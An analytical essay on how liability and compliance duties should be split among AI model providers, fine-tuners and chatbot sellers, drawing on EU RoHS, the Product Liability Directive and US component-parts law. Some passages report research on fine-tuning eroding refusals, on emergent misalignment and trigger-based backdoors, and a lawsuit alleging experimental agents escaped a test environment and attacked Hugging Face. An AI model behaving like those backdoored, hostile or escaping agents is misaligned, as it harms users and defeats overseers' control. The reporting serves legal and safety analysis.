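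For misuse, however, the preferred measure has a serious weakness. B's fine-tuning may make the model more willing to write a fraudulent message without changing how well it writes, reasons or answers questions, so its ability scores would stay the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risks, can change while its abilities do not, but they leave measuring tendencies to future work. Comparing individual answers could reveal the difference if the testers included suitable questions about fraud. But the established version of that test uses multiple-choice questions, whereas a fraudster would ask the model to write the message.

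## Why a model is harder to check than a component

RoHS can reasonably hold the charger brand responsible for lead that a solder maker used, largely because the brand can detect it. If the same rule applied to AI, Company C would need a comparable way to check the model behind its chatbot.

Chargers and chatbots differ on five points that affect how much a seller can check.

| Question | Lead in a charger | Fraud through a chatbot |
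|---|---|---|
| Can anyone measure the hazard against a fixed limit? | Yes: 0.1% of each material | No: there is no limit, and the result depends on the questions |
| Do safe parts make a safe whole? | Yes | Not reliably |
| Does the product stay the same after sale? | Yes | Often not |
| Does the harm depend on what the user does? | Partly: disposal matters, but the lead is there from the start | Almost entirely |
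| Can the seller see inside the part? | Yes, with a laboratory test | Only partly, even if it has a copy of the model |

A charger brand can find out how much lead is in its solder if it wants to, although the Swedish inspections showed that many brands check badly.

### A test without a limit

According to Wang and colleagues, a test of a single-purpose AI system has three useful features. Its target is obvious, because the developer built the system for one job. Its scope is definite, because testers know what sort of input the system will receive. Other testers can also repeat it. For example, a bank can test a model that predicts which borrowers will default by running it on old loans whose outcomes are known and counting the errors. A test for lead has all three features, and testers can compare the result with a legal limit.

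A general-purpose model has no single job, so testers usually measure broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues think the link between these scores and performance on real tasks is often weak.

C could write its own test. Suppose its staff make 500 requests for fraudulent messages and the chatbot refuses them all. If those requests were a random sample of what fraudsters ask for, C could be 95% confident that the chatbot complies with less than about 0.6% of such requests, because a chatbot that complied with 0.6% would have only a 5% chance of refusing all 500:

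(1 − 0.006)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A compliance rate of 0.5% would still give a fraudster about five usable messages per 1,000 requests. The sample is also not random, because C's staff can only guess what fraudsters will ask for, and fraudsters change their wording when a request fails.

C would also have to decide what rate is acceptable, because the law gives no figure. A stricter filter would let less fraud through but block more of D's genuine messages.

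### Harmless data, weaker refusals

A charger complies if every material in it is within the limits, so a brand can check its parts one at a time. The effect of training data on a model is less predictable, and B's transcripts could weaken A's refusals even if the transcripts contain nothing objectionable.

Researchers have known about this since 2023. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) summarises the early experiments, in which fine-tuning on innocuous, general-purpose data removed some of a model's safeguards. As its title indicates, fine-tuning can also make safety test results less consistent, so B may have trouble measuring the damage.

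*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) describes a similar result for two older models, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about seven billion parameters. After the researchers fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, film reviews labelled positive or negative, and computer code, the models complied with more harmful requests. The researchers treat this as a kind of forgetting and adapt methods that help a model keep old skills while it learns new ones.

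Fine-tuning does not always have this effect. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with the general models they are based on. Safety improved consistently in one family, UltraMedical, and got worse in three others, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe. In a fifth, MedGemma, the effect depended on the size of the model. The declines probably occurred because medical training rewards a model for following instructions, which can make it less likely to refuse any. B's training would have much the same effect, because it teaches the model to be an obliging customer-service agent.

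B is unlikely to prevent this by inspecting its transcripts. Automatic filters can remove openly harmful examples, but *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that they can miss harmless-looking examples that weaken safety. B therefore has to test the model after training it.

*SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for such tests, describes the company that did the fine-tuning as the party best placed to measure and repair the damage. Lexsi Labs, which licenses the library, has a commercial interest in that view, but no one else seems able to do the job. A could hardly test every modified version of its model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 modified versions of just four small models, only some of which had notes on safety.

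### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also cause problems that a test of refusals would miss. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. Each answer in the training data contained code with an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the researchers expected.

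They then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. For example, it suggested that a woman who was fed up with her husband might hire a killer. With GPT-4.1, a later model, the rate was about 50%.

Two comparisons suggest that insecure code alone did not cause this behavior. Models trained on secure code did not show it, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The researchers hypothesize that the model learns the apparent intention behind the answers as well as their content.

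The models that learned from insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. If C tested only for refusals, it could pass one of these models and put it on D's website. Betley and colleagues also produced models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word. C would find nothing wrong unless its test happened to include the trigger.

The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions the model is asked, a problem that an inspector who finds 37% lead in solder does not have. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers selected, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. A single rate also doesn't show what kind of misbehaviour occurred, so *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tests for eight kinds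 separately.

Not every model reacts this way. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent broad misbehaviour in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In most cases, stopping training earlier avoided the problem and kept over 90% of the improvement on the intended task. Betley and colleagues were less hopeful about stopping early, because the model they followed most closely kept learning its task while its misbehaviour increased. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried different training schedules and found none that gave clearly better behaviour for the same success on the training data.

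B's transcripts are much less worrying data than code with hidden security flaws. In one of the later experiments that Betley and colleagues review, at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before the wider misbehaviour appeared. The finding matters more for a company whose data contains a lot of bad advice, or whose supplier has tampered with the data.

B's options for fixing the problem also depend on A. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends testing a model at several stages of its training, and asks companies that offer fine-tuning through an API to give customers access to the intermediate versions. Without them, a customer can still train the model more gently, which removed 76.5% of the misbehaviour in the experiments. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, suppressing a pattern in the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning cut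 the rate of misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero, but B could do this only with access to the model's internals.

### What only the upstream provider can leave out

A can choose what the model never learns. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they first removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter used a list of keywords and removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. A more selective version sent suspicious documents to a small AI classifier, which used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

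The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and no better than chance on the harder version of the test. Their general abilities did not decline.

The researchers then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. The models still resisted learning it after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after the main training. The results of harmless fine-tuning are more useful for companies like B. When the researchers trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, the filtered models still lacked the missing material, while the safeguards added later quickly stopped working. B would train for longer, on a billion tokens of transcripts, but the result suggests that filtering is much more likely than trained refusals to survive B's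 fine-tuning.

B and C cannot filter the original training data, because they receive a model that has already learned from it. They would have to train a new model from scratch. They may also struggle to find out whether A filtered the data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

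These were small models. By the usual formula, each took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train, less than a quarter of the European Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model. Filtering is also hard to apply to fraud. It works by removing knowledge, and fraud has no obvious body of knowledge to remove, since a model that can write a polite reminder about an unpaid bill can also write a false one.

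Even with biology, a safe model did not guarantee a safe product. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer to each one. A search tool could supply such passages, so C might combine a carefully filtered model with an ordinary search tool and end up with a chatbot that can explain what A had filtered out. Testing the model alone would not reveal this. Some safeguards added after training helped, and the researchers recommend using them together with filtering, although no combination they tried withstood every attack.

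### After the sale

When A runs a model on its own computers, it can change the model overnight. If C tests its chatbot thoroughly in March and A replaces the model in April, C's results are for a product that no longer exists. The solder in a charger, by contrast, stays the same after the charger is sold. A charger brand has a similar problem when a supplier changes its plastic, but only with later batches.

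If A publishes the model's parameters, nobody can withdraw all the copies once people have downloaded them, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, which O'Brien and colleagues quote. A brand can at least ask buyers to return a charger, and an importer can destroy its stock.

AI agents may also behave differently in different workplaces, even when the software is unchanged. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine. The first attempt lost money. A later version, with better models and a second agent as its "CEO", did substantially better at Anthropic. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. This is only an anecdote, but it shows that a successful trial with one group of people may reveal little about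 how an agent will behave with another. The paper argues that the AI Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after its release, which is a weak assumption for agents.

### The same message, honest or fraudulent

An inspector can measure the lead in a charger before anyone throws the charger away. But if a model writes a warning that a customer's service will be disconnected, the warning may be honest or fraudulent depending on who sends it, and nobody can tell which from the text alone.

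The companies nearest the user have the best chance of telling misuse from legitimate use. C can restrict its chatbot to questions about telephone bills, and D can stop a visitor who asks for hundreds of messages. A could not impose such rules on all its customers, because some of them are in the business of sending bulk letters.

If C's chatbot uses A's model through an API, A may be able to see patterns that C and D cannot, such as the same suspicious requests arriving through several companies' products. It can then warn them or cut off access. If A has published the model and C runs its own copy, A can't see the requests.

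Williams and colleagues suggest that upstream companies could also limit which modifications their customers may make, but warn that overly strict limits could stifle innovation. Each company can therefore prevent some misuse in ways the others can't. RoHS can reasonably put the whole duty on the brand, because a brand that rejects the leaded solder has dealt with the hazard. C can reject A's model, but it cannot identify a model that nobody can misuse.

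### What travels down the chain

C might make up for some of these difficulties if A told it enough about the model, but many companies seem to disclose little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 questions about what they make public. The average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

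The researchers changed many of the questions and added several companies, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. But most of the companies scored in both years scored lower the second time, Meta by 29 points and Mistral by 37. Some stopped publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed how much compute it used to train its model in 2024 but not in 2025, although it was still among the three highest scorers. B needs the compute figure to apply the EU's one-third test.

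Training data and compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Companies were more willing to publish safety test results, but often without enough detail for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. This matters to C because a model may score well on questions that were in its training data.

The index measures public disclosure, and A may tell C more in private. The EU's duty to inform customers was only a few months old when the index appeared, and the Commission could not yet enforce it. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which is encouraging for a RoHS-like rule. Perhaps their customers insist on knowing what they are buying, which is how RoHS got component makers to disclose what was in their parts. But this is only a guess, because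 companies that care more about transparency may also prefer to sell to businesses.

C could download an open model, inspect all its parameters and still not know what A had trained it to do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A charger brand, by contrast, does not need to know how a cable maker mixed its plastic if a laboratory can measure the lead in the finished cable.

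C may not even know who its suppliers are. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 large model providers and used automated searches to collect more than 13,000 public documents dated from November 2022 to October 2026, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. They then used a language model to extract the relationships between companies. The resulting map includes about 9,700 organisations, but it lacks private deals and its coverage is best around the largest providers. A small fine-tuner like B, with one supplier and a dozen customers, could easily be absent.

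Sony also had trouble tracing its cadmium, but it could confirm that the metal was there before it knew the source. If C's chatbot starts helping fraudsters, C may not be able to tell whether the cause is A's training, B's transcripts or its own instructions. Cen and colleagues warn that responsibility fragments when many organisations produce a system together, and they see mapping the links between them as a necessary step towards restoring it.

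Gardhouse and colleagues expect agents to widen the information gaps between the model provider, the system provider and the deployer. They doubt that requiring a provider to disclose more will be enough when responsibility is spread so widely. Even if A's documentation described its model accurately, D could still be unable to learn from it what an agent will do with access to D's customer accounts.

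### When nobody sells the finished product

So far, C has stood between A and the fraudster, but some attackers do not need C. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers were using software designed to help organisations test their own defences. They combined it with cheap open models, or bought access to commercial models from illegal resellers and combined it with those.

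In that case, the attacker assembles the finished system, much as a hobbyist might build a charger at home with leaded solder. RoHS does not cover the hobbyist, who places nothing on the market. A rule that made the seller of the finished AI product responsible would likewise apply to no one, unless it treated the publisher of the testing software as the seller. But that software has a legitimate use, and its publisher did not supply the model.

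How A can prevent misuse depends on how the attacker got the model. If an illegal reseller supplied access, the model is still on A's computers, and A can look for unusual accounts and close them. If A published the model, A's last chance to prevent misuse was before release, when it chose the training data and decided whether to publish. In either case, a duty that reaches A only through its customers' demands would achieve little, because these customers don't want a safer model.

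The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC did not present this as a new kind of danger. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and a typical attacker could have gained the same abilities without the tools.

However, Mozilla estimates that open models are only about four months behind the best commercial ones. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well in the institute's cyber tests as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. In the institute's 2025 tests, the lag was six to ten months. The institute cautions that open models may not match the latest jumps in ability as quickly. But if they do, any safeguard that depends on a company in the middle of the chain will protect against a new ability for only a few months.

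### The reply from software law

Ordinary software also changes after sale, contains parts that other people wrote and attracts criminals, yet EU law still makes its sellers responsible. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation from 2024, sets cybersecurity standards for manufacturers of products with digital elements. Williams and colleagues note that these products include AI systems. The manufacturer must take care when it builds in third-party components and must fix security flaws after the sale, and it remains responsible even if somebody else wrote the faulty code.

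This is a good answer to the objection that models keep changing, because it shows that legislators can keep the RoHS idea of one responsible seller without assuming that the seller's work ends when the product reaches the shop. It also weakens the objection that C cannot see inside A's model, since few companies read every line of the software they buy.

A security flaw is usually easier to fix than harmful behavior in a model. An engineer can often trace the flaw to particular lines of code, correct them and send the correction to every customer. A model's tendency to write fraudulent messages is not in particular lines of code. A can retrain the model, but then somebody has to check what else has changed. C cannot retrain a model that it reaches only through A's API. It can add a filter, restrict the chatbot to fewer subjects or find another supplier, which may be enough in some cases.

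Cybersecurity law is also mainly about attacks on a product. If a criminal used C's chatbot to steal D's customer records, the Cyber Resilience Act would be relevant. But the fraudster on D's website got the chatbot to write his messages just by asking, without breaking into anything.

The Act's approach to bought-in components may suit C better than the stricter RoHS approach. A duty to take care over components would require C to ask A for test results, run its own tests on telephone fraud and respond when D reported a problem. C could do all of that without knowing exactly what was in the model.

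## Who pays when an AI product causes harm

RoHS gives no claim to the toddler who chewed the leaded charger cable, but under EU product liability law the parents can sue both the charger brand and the cable maker. The 1985 directive already counted component makers as producers, and its replacement, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), keeps that rule and extends it to software. American courts also allow claims against component makers, but they usually don't hold a supplier liable if its part was sound.

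Both bodies of law deal mainly with injuries and damaged property. The retired teacher in the fraud example lost money instead, and that is a bigger obstacle for her than the number of companies in the chain.

### What counts as a product and as damage

Article 4 of the directive includes software in its definition of a product. Under Recital 13, which DataGuidance's notice *EU* (2024) highlights, the developer of an AI system should count as a manufacturer. Software that customers use through the cloud can also be a product, and Austria's draft law expressly covers it, according to the law firm Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). A's model can therefore be a product when A offers it directly and a component when C builds it into a chatbot.

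Only people can claim under the directive, so a company that loses customers because of a faulty chatbot gets nothing. Article 6 limits claims to certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything used exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for work

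A victim can also recover financial losses that result from such damage, like wages lost after an injury. But the teacher's loss of her savings did not result from an injury or a broken possession. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and the directive's explanatory text gives it as an example of harm that does not by itself trigger liability. If the fraud made her clinically depressed, she might be able to claim for her treatment, but still not for the savings.

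Suppose instead that she installs a program because of the message, and the program erases the only copies of her family photographs. The directive covers that loss, but she still has to show that a defect in someone's product caused it.

To recover the savings, she has to rely on other national law, which Article 2 leaves in place. She usually has to prove that a company was at fault, and countries differ on whether carelessness that causes only financial loss is enough. Germany's general rule on negligence covers harm to health and property but not purely financial loss, which French law compensates more readily.

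The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. According to Wolf Theiss, the Commission withdrew the proposal in early 2025. The directive might have helped the teacher in a country whose law already protected her savings, but it would not have added that protection to German law.

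### Which countries are ready

EU governments have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the old directive covered only products supplied before that date, so neither would have applied to a product first supplied on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

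At least five countries have passed laws to implement the EU Product Liability Directive. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, and Wolf Theiss adds Slovakia. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the German law will cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December.

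Many others look likely to be late. In late November Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania had draft laws but had not passed them. Reed Smith had found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain, though that may have changed since. A directive binds governments, so a victim in a country that misses the deadline generally cannot rely on it against a company. Bulgaria's draft deals with this by applying the new rules retroactively to products supplied after 8 December.

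If C launched its chatbot in November 2026, the old rules still apply to it, at least until C changes it so much that it becomes a new product. Lawyers disagreed about whether those rules covered software.

### Suing the whole chain

Suppose one of D's customers asks the chatbot why her router has stopped working. The chatbot tells her to open the router's power supply while it is plugged in. She gets a severe shock, and her treatment and lost earnings come to €60,000.

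If the chatbot is defective, C is liable under Article 8 as its manufacturer. C's liability includes defects in the parts it integrated, so it cannot defend itself by blaming A's model. The RoHS rule applies the same principle. But the maker of a component is also liable if a defect in it made the finished product defective. If A's model gives dangerous electrical advice to anyone who asks, the customer can sue A, although she has never dealt with A and may not have heard of it.

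Under Article 12, companies liable for the same damage can be jointly and severally liable, which means the customer can demand the whole €60,000 from any one of them. Suppose A pays her, and a court decides that A, B and C should each bear a third. A can recover €20,000 from B. If C is bankrupt, the customer still keeps her full compensation, but A may be left bearing €40,000, depending on national rules about sharing the shortfall.

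None of the companies can use a contract to limit what it owes her. They can still promise to indemnify each other, as the charger brand and the cable maker could. A company that buys a part from a small software company can also agree to give up its right to recover money from that supplier.

#### What lets a component maker off

Article 11 gives the maker of a component a defence if the fault lies in the design of the finished product or in instructions from its manufacturer. If A's model normally warns people about mains electricity, but C configured the chatbot to answer in one sentence and leave out warnings, the defect is in C's design and A is not liable. If C ordered a model from B and specified that B's training should remove safety warnings, B could rely on C's instructions. A cable maker has the same defence if the brand insisted on a plastic containing lead.

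Companies can also escape liability if the defect probably arose after they supplied the product, but not if it comes from software, or the lack of a safety update, within the manufacturer's control. Control includes being able to supply updates. If A replaces the model inside C's chatbot, A can be liable for a defect that the new version introduced. The directive deals with changes after sale much better than RoHS, which has little need to cover them.

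Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. B might argue that it could not have known that harmless transcripts could make a model less cautious. This would be hard to argue, because researchers have been publishing such results since 2023, and the test is what was known at the time, whether or not B had read it. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude this defence, so B could not use it there.

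#### The fine-tuner

B can be liable no matter how little computing power it used, because its version of the model is software it produced, which makes B at least the maker of a component. Under Article 8(2), a company also counts as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it.

If product safety rules set a threshold for what counts as a substantial modification, that threshold applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk. A court may have to decide whether the European Commission's one-third test for training compute counts as such a threshold. If it does, B's modification is far below it. If it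 does not, the answer depends on whether B made the model more dangerous, which is much closer to the RoHS rule for the dealer who resolders chargers.

A modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect. The dealer can prove this easily if the shock came from the plug and he changed only the circuit board. B would find it much harder, because fine-tuning can change how a model behaves on subjects that were not in the training data.

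The division of liability between A and B also depends on what A allowed. The directive treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. If A sells fine-tuning as a service, it may not be able to deny responsibility for how B fine-tuned the model. It is less clear whether a general permission in a licence amounts to consent.

#### Companies abroad, deployers and free software

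If A is outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative in the EU are also liable. The AI Act requires most foreign model providers to appoint a representative, and the directive's definition of a representative covers anyone with a written mandate to perform specified tasks for a manufacturer. A small firm in Dublin that agreed to keep A's technical file could therefore have to pay compensation for an electric shock. It is not settled whether the two kinds of representative are legally the same, but the firm would be wise to ask A for an indemnity.

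D only uses the chatbot, so it is normally not liable as a manufacturer. It becomes liable as one if it puts its own name on the chatbot and presents itself as the maker, as telephone companies often do. If D counts as a distributor, it is liable only if no responsible company in the EU can be found and D fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the customer's request.

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a student who publishes a model as a hobby is not liable under it. But if C builds that model into a product it sells, C can be liable for the model's defects, as Wolf Theiss notes of the Austrian draft, and C has nobody to recover the money from. A company that gives away a model to attract customers for its paid services is less certain to be exempt, since free supply can still be commercial.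 The directive's exemption depends on why and how the company supplied the software, whereas the AI Act's depends mostly on the terms of the licence.

### Proving a defect in a model

As under the 1985 rules, the customer who got the shock must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This would be hard even for an expert, and she may not be able to get the chatbot to repeat its answer.

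The directive lets the court order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and records of the conversation, once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible. If the company fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. If technical complexity still makes her case excessively difficult to prove, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

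Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", so the same claim might succeed in Sweden but fail in Austria.

A breach of a compliance duty can also help a victim, because a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to protect against the kind of damage the victim suffered. The toddler's parents might therefore benefit from this presumption if the lead exceeded the RoHS limit, though the brand would argue that the limit is there to protect waste workers and the environment. A woman who became ill after someone used an app to make a fake nude of her might similarly benefit if the app breached the AI Act's ban on systems without safeguards. The teacher can't use the presumption, because no safety rule requires C to prevent its chatbot from writing fraudulent messages.

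Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) object to putting the full regulatory burden on one party. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, they argue that no one in an AI supply chain has a complete picture of the system, so that party would be liable for things outside its knowledge and control. Microsoft, which develops and resells AI, funded the research.

Their argument is about regulation and is weaker when applied to compensation. Joint liability may be unfair to A if A pays for C's mistake, but A can try to recover the money from C. The injured customer knows less than any of the companies, and if she had to work out which of them was at fault, often nobody would pay.

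### The American rule for suppliers of parts

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and much of it comes from court decisions. The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises it in *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which many courts follow. Under its rule on components, often called the component parts doctrine, a supplier is liable if a defect in the component caused the harm. If the component was sound, the supplier is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the design of the finished product, and the integration made that product defective and caused the harm.

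A company that sells a part without defects and leaves the design of the finished product to its customer is therefore generally not liable for harm the product causes. Courts reason that the maker of a part with many uses cannot become an expert in every product that contains it. Giving a customer technical advice about the part is usually not substantial participation, but helping to design the finished product can be.

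A case about jaw implants shows how harsh this can be. DuPont sold Teflon to a small Texas company, Vitek, which used it in implants for people with damaged jaw joints. Many of the implants broke up inside patients' jaws. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont. In 1996 a federal appeals court rejected their claims, because Teflon was suitable for many purposes and Vitek had designed the implant.

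A will argue that its model is like Teflon, because it goes into thousands of products, most of them harmless, and A had no part in designing C's chatbot. But A's model determines what a chatbot says more than Teflon determines how an implant behaves. A also trains its model to hold conversations and refuse some requests, so a court might well find that a model that gives dangerous advice is itself defective. If A's engineers spent a month at C's office helping design the chatbot, the second situation might apply even if the model was sound.

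The EU directive has no equivalent of that second situation. Under the directive, the supplier of a component that is not defective is not liable, however closely it worked with the manufacturer, unless its role was so large that it also became a manufacturer of the finished product.

### Google and the chatbot company

An American court has applied this rule to a large language model at an early stage of a case. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to artificial characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders and Google.

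Google had not marketed the app and said it had not designed or managed it. But the founders had developed conversational models at Google before leaving to start their own company. Garcia's complaint also alleged that Google had supplied technology and computing services, knowing the risks.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as how it dealt with children, rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also let the claim against Google as a component maker proceed, because she found that the complaint plausibly alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app and that the integration had made the app defective.

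At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so the decision did not establish that Google had done any of this. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, and the court never decided the question. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* therefore shows that a model supplier can face an expensive lawsuit over someone else's chatbot, but not that it would lose. The two companies also had unusually close links, so a company that only sells API access to its model would have a much better argument for dismissal.

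Google's presence in the case also mattered because Character.AI, once valued at over $1 billion, had declared bankruptcy, as Futurism reported in October 2026. In December the company announced a bid of just over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. A bankrupt company usually pays creditors with security over its assets first, and a family with an unpaid claim has to share what is left with the other creditors. If only the seller of the finished product is liable, as under RoHS, the family has nobody else to sue, which is the same problem Vitek's patients had.

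### When the harm is a crime

No one meant to hurt the customer who opened her power supply, but the teacher lost her photographs because a fraudster wanted to rob her. The obvious defence for every company in the chain is therefore that the fraudster caused the harm.

Article 13 of the directive partly rejects this defence. A third party's act that contributed to the damage does not reduce the company's liability. The explanatory text gives the example of a hacker who exploits a security flaw in a product. But this rule helps a victim only if the product was defective and the defect was a cause of the damage. The companies would dispute both points.

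A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, among other things. The teacher could argue that C sold the chatbot for questions about telephone bills, that anyone could have foreseen that someone would try to use it for fraud, and that limiting it to its subject would have been cheap. C could reply that a program, like a word processor, does not become unsafe because somebody uses it to write a lie. The reply is stronger in A's case, because honest companies need such warnings too.

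The teacher has a better case if C advertised a filter that would stop fraud, because Article 7 requires courts to consider whether a product whose very purpose is to prevent damage has failed to do so. But a safer model that A releases next year won't by itself make this year's version defective.

Even if the chatbot was defective, the fraudster could have written one message himself in ten minutes and sent it to several hundred people. If he would have done so, the chatbot's failure to refuse arguably did not cause the loss. The argument would be weaker if the chatbot had tailored each message to its victim, and weaker still if the crime needed knowledge the criminal didn't have.

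American courts ask a similar question about whether a crime breaks the chain of causation. A crime that nobody could have expected usually breaks it. But if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless, the defendant remains liable. For example, if a hotel hands out room keys without checking names and a thief uses one to rob a guest, the hotel can't escape liability by blaming the thief.

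The defendant need not have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite cases from several common-law countries for the principle that only the kind of harm must be foreseeable. They focus mainly on AI agents that act unpredictably, and argue that published incidents put companies on notice that agents may exceed their instructions. The same reasoning applies to fraud. Once reports describe criminals using chatbots to write scam messages, C can hardly claim to be surprised by such fraud.

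To hold C liable, the victim must show not only that the fraud was foreseeable but also that C could reasonably have made its product safer. Knife makers can foresee that some kitchen knives will be used in stabbings, but courts do not normally make them pay. C could do much more to prevent fraud than a knife maker can to prevent stabbings.

### Lawsuits over what users and agents do

In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the son's delusions about her. In January 2026 the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York, alleging that its chatbot Grok had produced sexualised fake images of her. St. Clair's case is closer to deliberate misuse, because she alleges that users asked Grok for the images.

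In both cases, the company that trained the model also ran the chatbot, so neither case can settle what a model supplier owes when another company runs the chatbot.

California sued OpenAI in mid-November 2026 over a cyberattack on Hugging Face in July. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI leaves out or removes some safeguards while it trains and tests its models, and that it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint states that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on the state's allegations.

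No customer misused anything in this case, and OpenAI had not put the experimental models on sale, so a rule based on first supply would not cover them. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state relies instead on a law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, an old legal claim against activities that endanger the community, such as polluting a river. A public nuisance claim doesn't require a product or a sale.

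The complaint in *People v. OpenAI Foundation* asks for an end to the danger, a court order and civil penalties, so the lawsuit resembles the enforcement of a compliance duty more than a claim for damages. The case may help establish how carefully a company must test its models, but it would not compensate a fraud victim.

The EU directive would not help Hugging Face either, because only individuals, not companies, can claim under it. It could help someone injured by an unreleased model, because a company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer and can be liable once it puts the product into service in the EU.

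Congress could replace some of this state law with a national rule. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. The bill, still a proposal, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court for defects such as unsafe design or missing warnings. A company that deploys a system could also be liable, mainly if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would put primary responsibility further up the supply chain than RoHS does, although much would depend on whether courts treated A, C or both as the developer.

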